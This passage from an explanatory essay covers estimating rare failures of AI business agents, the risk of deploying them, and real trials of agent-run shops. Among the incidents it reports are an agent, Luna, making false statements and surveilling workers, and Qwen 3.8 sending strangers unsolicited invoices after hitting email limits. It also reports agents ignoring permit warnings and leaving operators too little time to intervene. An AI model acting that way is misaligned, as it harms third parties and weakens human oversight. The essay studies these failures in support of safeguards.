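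Even the better estimates varied widely, with standard deviations larger than their means. The reference probability of 1.24 in 100,000 was also uncertain, since it corresponds to only about 13 toxic stories among 1,048,576 ordinary samples.

For a shop, the cash balance is an obvious signal, but cash can be low because the shop is in trouble or because it has just bought good stock. A poorly chosen signal could make splitting less efficient than ordinary runs. Liu and colleagues tested the method on short stories and answers to harmful requests, not on agents.

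Importance sampling changes the agent itself. The evaluator runs a modified model that fails more often, then gives each failure a weight to correct for the change:

estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) × Σ [*p*(*yᵢ*) / *q*(*yᵢ*)] × *fᵢ*

Here *p*(*yᵢ*) and *q*(*yᵢ*) are the probabilities that the original and modified models produce output *yᵢ*, and *fᵢ* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure that is 500 times as likely in the modified model as in the original counts as 1/500 of a failure.

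Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjusted a model's parameters to make a chosen event more common. They tested more than 300 events, some with a probability of one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, such as an unusual token appearing, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. The events occurred in outputs of at most 50 tokens from models with up to 2.6 billion parameters.

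Long runs are much harder to reweight because a run's weight is the product of one ratio for every token. Suppose each ratio varies randomly by about 1%. With 50 tokens per run, weighted runs give an estimate almost as precise as the same number of unweighted runs. With 100,000 tokens per run, a few enormous weights dominate the estimate, so 100,000 weighted runs give an estimate only about as precise as five unweighted runs would.

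The method also needs access to the model's parameters, so it can't be used on closed models. If the modified model rarely follows one of the routes to failure, the estimate may be too low and still look precise. For business agents, changing the mix of worlds seems more practical, since each run then needs only one weight, based on its type of world.

### Extrapolating from the worst results

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that uses the largest observed values to estimate still larger ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used it to predict how a model's worst responses would change as the number of requests grew. For each request, they measured the probability *p* of a harmful output, which can be above zero even if no harmful output has appeared. They converted it to a score,

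ψ = −log(−log *p*)

and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer requests. Suppose one request in 100 has a harm probability above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1% (invented figures). The line then predicts that one in 10,000 will be above 4.6% and one in 100,000 above 13%.

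Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of how likely a model is to give instructions for making any of 19 dangerous substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted the highest probability that any single request would produce a harmful response in a larger set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000.

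However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

They also forecast whether models would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown, but the models only answered multiple-choice questions. In both experiments, the test and deployment requests came from the same distribution.

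Forecasts did worse in later tests on real user prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. A forecast can fail, for example, when deployment contains a rare kind of input that is missing from the test.

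Schwarzer and Niekum also applied the method to an agent that had to cross a grid to reach a goal, which they believe is the method's first use outside language models. About 0.15% of the grid layouts contained many traps. A test set of 96 layouts usually included none of these, while a deployment set of 1,920 included about three. They designed the task so that the original forecast would fail, then retrained the agent to make its worst results more predictable. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, about as much as ordinary training for better performance did. Adding a statistical correction raised the factor to 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training with the same correction.

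Neither study forecast failures in long runs by language-model agents. World seeds could replace requests, but estimating the probability of ruin on each seed would take many runs. An evaluator could instead extrapolate from the lowest cash balance in each run, though this would still need far more data than most benchmarks have. Jones and colleagues fitted their line to the top ten of at least 100 scores, and an evaluator with only ten runs has no separate tail to fit.

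Bankruptcies may also have different causes from ordinary bad years. In E-Commerce Bench, two of GPT-5.5's five runs went bankrupt, but a bell curve fitted to the other three would put the chance of ending with nothing at about 0.01%.

### How often and how much

Even an accurate ruin rate doesn't tell an owner how much money is at risk. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding when an agent should carry out an action, defines the expected harm of a step as the probability that it is wrong multiplied by the consequence if it is. The same distinction applies to a whole run:

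expected loss from ruin = probability of ruin × average loss when ruin occurs

A simulation can help estimate the probability of a disaster, but its rules largely determine the size of the loss. An agent in Vending-Bench can lose little more than its stake, and E-Commerce Bench closed GPT-5.5's two bankrupt shops when each was only about ¥10,500 in debt. These limits also constrain any expected shortfall calculated from the scores.

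An agent running a real business could sign a long lease, sell a dangerous product or break the law. Business Arena simulates some of these risks, and MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 compliance violations and $51,750 in fines per run. But the simulator's designers chose the fines, and the agent uses simulated tools, not a live storefront or a real inbox.

If a failure could create a liability of $10 million, 299 clean runs would still be consistent with an expected loss of up to $100,000 per run. Running the same simulation more times would not improve the $10 million estimate, so a better one has to come from contracts, credit limits, insurance and the law.

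## When should spread stop someone from deploying an agent?

Suppose a shop owner can choose between two agents. Agent A earns 100 in 95% of runs and loses 1,000 in the other 5%, so its mean profit is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. Agent B earns 30 in every run. A has the higher mean, but the better choice depends on how many times the owner will run the agent and how much a loss of 1,000 would hurt.

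### One shop or a thousand

| Runs | Expected total for A | Total for B | Chance of at least one disaster | Chance that A earns less than B | Chance that A loses money overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 30 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 12 | 540 | 360 | 46% | 46% | 12% |
| 100 | 4,500 | 3,000 | 99% | 23% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 45,000 | 30,000 | nearly 100% | 3% | nearly 0% |

If failures are independent, a firm that uses A in a thousand shops will have about 50 disasters and will almost certainly still earn more than it would with B. With twelve shops, a single disaster cuts A's total to 100, well below B's 360.

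An owner with one shop gets a single result, either 100 or −1,000. Choosing A can still be right if the owner can easily afford to lose 1,000 and takes many unrelated risks of similar size, because the gains and losses will average out. If a loss of 1,000 would close the business, the owner should choose B.

The standard deviation isn't enough to make this choice. Agent A's is about 240, but an agent that loses 10 in 95% of runs and earns 1,090 in the rest has about the same standard deviation and the same mean, 45, and its worst result is a loss of 10.

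A short test may also miss the problem. Agent A has a 60% chance of completing ten runs without a disaster, in which case its measured mean would be 100 and its standard deviation zero.

### When profits go back into the business

Suppose the owner has 2,000, reinvests all of it after every run, and sees profits and losses grow in proportion to the capital. A then multiplies the money by 1.05 in a good run and by 0.5 in a bad one, while B always multiplies it by 1.015. The growth rate is the average logarithm of these factors:

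A: 0.95 × ln 1.05 + 0.05 × ln 0.5 ≈ 0.0117

B: ln 1.015 ≈ 0.0149

A's average gain per run is 2.25%, compared with 1.5% for B, but A has the lower growth rate. After 100 runs, owners who chose A have on average 9.3 times the money they started with, but the median owner has only 3.2 times. Every owner who chose B has 4.4 times their starting money. Much of A's high mean comes from a few owners who had almost no disasters, and 56% of owners who chose A end up with less than they would have had with B.

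A cash reserve can make A the better choice again. If the owner always keeps half the money in the bank, it grows by about 0.9% per run with A and 0.75% with B. With these odds, the money grows faster with A whenever a disaster costs less than about 39% of it. An owner who has only 1,000 would lose everything in the first disaster.

### Losses larger than the stake

A's advantage also depends on the size of the loss, which is often harder to estimate than its probability. If the loss from a disaster is 1,300 instead of 1,000, the two agents have the same mean. At 1,900, A only breaks even on average.

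Some of the loss may fall on other people. Suppose each disaster costs the owner 1,000 and customers another 1,000. The owner still averages a profit of 45 per run, but the owner and customers together lose 5 on average. An owner who is not liable for the customers' losses would have a financial reason to deploy an agent that does more harm than good. Making the owner liable for the full 2,000 would remove that reason.

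Money can't fully compensate for some harms, such as a serious injury. A deployer can set a maximum acceptable probability of such harm, then choose the most profitable agent within that limit. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly leaves safety out of its overall reliability score and treats it as a hard constraint, because an average can hide a 1% chance of catastrophe.

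Keeping the chance of disaster over twelve runs below 1% requires that fewer than about one run in 1,200 end in disaster. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3,600 runs without a disaster.

### Copies that fail together

The firm with a thousand shops benefits from averaging only if its failures are largely independent. If the results of any two shops have a correlation of ρ, then *n* shops average out luck only as well as this number of independent shops:

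*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

If the correlation ρ between shops' profits is only 0.1, averaging over a thousand shops reduces variance about as much as averaging over ten independent ones. For agent A, the standard deviation of the average profit per shop rises from about 8 to about 76, so the firm could easily lose money overall. Adding more shops can never raise the effective number of independent shops above 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

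Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, estimate that ten agents built on the same model have the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. They had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies tended to get the same questions wrong, with a correlation of 0.70, which gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70) ≈ 1.4. Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) cite this estimate in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*.

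Using 40 copies instead of five barely changed the effective number of independent forecasters. Agents built on different models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them were equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Preference optimization is a training step that makes a model more likely to give answers labeled as preferred. In a separate comparison, Begin and colleagues found that it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 for another small model, Tulu 3 8B.

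These figures don't carry over directly to shops. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which may have made the models' errors unusually similar. The correlation also reflects which questions are hard for the model, not luck in repeated attempts at the same question. For a chain of shops, the equivalent of a hard question would be a change in tariffs or a new kind of fraud that the model handles badly everywhere. Repeated runs in one fixed market can't reveal such a weakness unless that market contains the problem.

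Bencsik and colleagues observed a shared mistake of this kind. Their agents built models to predict returns on futures contracts, then staked virtual money on the predictions. Before the scored rounds, the agents could test their models on a practice year in which the usual patterns were reversed. Eight agents then inverted their predictions, at least one of them after copying another agent's inverted entry. Of the 25 stakes on inverted predictions, 24 lost money, compared with 16 of the 714 other stakes.

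They also estimate that eight Claude Opus 5.5 agents provided only about as much information as 1.2 independent agents, because their daily results had a correlation of 0.81. For Kimi K3 agents, the correlation was between 0.44 and 0.51. Some of this correlation probably comes from days that were hard for any agent to predict. Neither study measured how often copies of an agent go bankrupt together.

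### What happened with real money

Real customers can deliberately exploit an agent's weaknesses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes seven office vending machines run by agents, which customers tried to trick, often several times a day. One agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 from that credit. Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000. A trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on others, so a chain of machines running the same model could fail together.

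None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in to help. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) mentions another vending machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded it to give away all its stock.

Andon Labs later tried larger businesses. It gave a Gemini-based agent called Mona a budget of $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that after about a month, the café had spent more than $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of goods. Some of the money went on setting up the café, but Mona also ordered canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used and 3,000 rubber gloves.

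Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café earned.

In San Francisco, an agent called Luna received $100,000 and a three-year lease to run a shop, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. A business can take on obligations, such as this lease, that last longer than any test. In September, Slashdot relayed a report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

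Luna also affected people who had no share in the business. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists false statements about the shop, employee surveillance and a mistaken attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs has built in protections for the workers its agents employ.

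In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300, a computer and up to 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing from outside customers and spent about $360 of their combined $2,100. Running the models cost another $2,800, or about $400 each.

Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. Grok 4.5 sent another $81 in invoices and emailed hundreds of job seekers. Bottleneck Labs halted both agents and voided the invoices.

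Each model had only one run, so this trial can't measure run-to-run variance. Bottleneck Labs' earlier 24-hour trial, *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, doesn't count as a repeat. In it, GPT-5.6 Sol took over an existing phone app with 61 users, set up a $99.50 campaign that paid testers to buy the app, and ended with 66 users, no new revenue and $99.50 less cash.

These trials can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it would happen. All 15 businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench, which tested newer models, also lost money. An owner who expects similar results doesn't need to measure the spread before deciding whether to deploy, because the average is a loss.

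### Which safeguards limit the damage?

Each of Bottleneck Labs' agents had a $300 bank balance, which limited what it could spend from its account but not what it could bill other people. A limit on one tool can also push an agent to use another. Qwen switched to invoices after it reached its email limits, reasoning that the payment service would email them.

Pan and colleagues used scripted strategies to measure the effect of spending controls in Business Arena. A strategy that began with small advertising tests gained $21.45 in net worth per advertising dollar, compared with $4.94 for one without controls. But the uncontrolled strategy spent almost six times as much, so by these figures it gained more in total. The comparison shows that controls can make spending more efficient, but it doesn't show whether they reduce the spread between runs.

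A stop rule, such as closing a shop when its balance falls below a set level, works best when losses build up slowly. It can't undo a single bad contract, and it stops runs that would have recovered. In E-Commerce Bench, closing every shop on its first overdrawn morning would have ended 17 runs, seven of which went on to survive the year.

Human approval can catch a single large mistake before it takes effect. Suppose a reviewer prevents 80% of agent A's disasters, and those runs earn nothing instead of losing 1,000. A's mean rises from 45 to 85, before paying the reviewer, and the chance of at least one disaster in twelve runs falls from 46% to 11%. A's mean would stay above B's as long as review cost less than 55 per run.

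The 80% is invented, and the vending machine trials don't provide a real figure because they had no comparison without human review. They do show that people can catch serious errors. In one case, human review stopped an agent from emailing MIT to license algorithms for a customer who was only pretending to have a $1 million budget. In another, an agent had sold goods for $40 that would cost it about $493,000, including a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone questioned whether the sale was viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and later canceled orders. Richard and colleagues also warn that having an operator present doesn't guarantee oversight, because agents can leave the operator too little time to intervene.

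Fixed legal checks don't depend on the agent remembering to act. In one Business Arena run, DeepSeek V4 Pro received a warning that it was trading without a permit and noted the problem in its reasoning, but never applied for the missing certificate. It broke the rules 34 times and paid $80,000 in fines, equal to its starting capital. Software that blocked every sale without a permit would have prevented these violations.

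Pan and colleagues' scripted strategies checked permits before trading and paid no fines. But the scripts differed from the language models in many other ways, and Pan and colleagues did not test the same agent with and without the check. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 also avoided fines without the check.

Telling the agent exactly how to do the work may reduce the spread. Bencsik and colleagues found that the returns of Opus 5.5 agents had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points when the prompt specified a simple forecasting method, compared with 5.4 points when it specified a more complex one. The simpler method also earned 5.1 points more on average. Letting agents decide how much to stake barely changed their average return. But in separate tests without staking, giving agents more freedom did not steadily increase the spread in their forecasting scores. The choice of method may therefore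 matter more than how much freedom the agent has.

### Why restarts don't recover real money

Keeping the best of several runs works in a simulation because the failed attempts use only computing time. Pan and colleagues say they test agents in a simulated market first because real losses can't be undone.

If agent A runs three real shops, at least one will almost certainly make a profit, but there is a 14% chance that at least one will have a disaster. The owner still has to pay for that disaster after closing the shop. Restarting the agent's software may clear a confused history, but the debts, orders and angry customers remain.

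An owner could instead test several plans in a simulation and carry out only the best one. This helps only to the extent that the simulation predicts the real market.

### What testing guidance asks about repeatability

Richard and colleagues list eight assumptions that established testing methods rely on and that agents weaken. One is that behavior is repeatable. They think that as methods mature, testers could still support narrow claims, such as a measured range of run-to-run variance within a defined set of missions.

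They also treat deployment as a continuing decision, with monitoring and someone responsible for the remaining risk. Rabanser and colleagues similarly recommend repeating identical tasks, changing the instructions and environment, and testing again over time. They suggest that an organization set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from trial to full use, and that it require more reliability when no person checks the agent's work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it works unchecked.

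Neither work sets a universal limit on spread. Such a limit would be hard to justify, because a failure rate that one business can tolerate can ruin another.

### Will better models make the problem small?

The optimistic view is that unreliable behavior comes mostly from a lack of ability, so failures should become rare as models improve. The leading models in Vending-Bench 2 have already stopped going bankrupt.

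Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University found slower progress on a broader measure of reliability. They ran 15 models, released over about two years, five times per task on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service. Accuracy rose much more than reliability, which improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the general tasks. Newer models broke fewer rules and judged their own accuracy better, but their results were only modestly consistent from run to run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

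Their measure of consistent outcomes can, however, hide progress that matters to an owner. For a task that an agent completes with probability *p*, the score is

(2*p* − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. It can therefore stay the same even when failures become much less common. An agent that improves from 10% to 90% success scores 0.64 both before and after, although its failure rate has fallen by a factor of nine. Knowing which tasks an agent consistently fails is still useful, because its owner can give those tasks to someone else.

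Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be consistent, but they argue that current models are far from perfect and that evaluators keep introducing harder tasks. Owners may also give better models more work and larger sums of money to handle. If the share of runs that end in disaster falls from 5% to 0.5% but the number of runs rises from 12 to 120, the chance of at least one disaster is still about 45%. If each disaster also costs ten times as much, the expected total loss rises tenfold.

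Profits can grow too. If agent A's failure rate falls to 0.5% while its gains and losses both become ten times as large, its mean profit rises from 45 to 945 per run. A firm that can afford to lose 10,000 still benefits despite the higher stakes, but an owner whom that loss would bankrupt may still be better off giving the improved agent a smaller budget.
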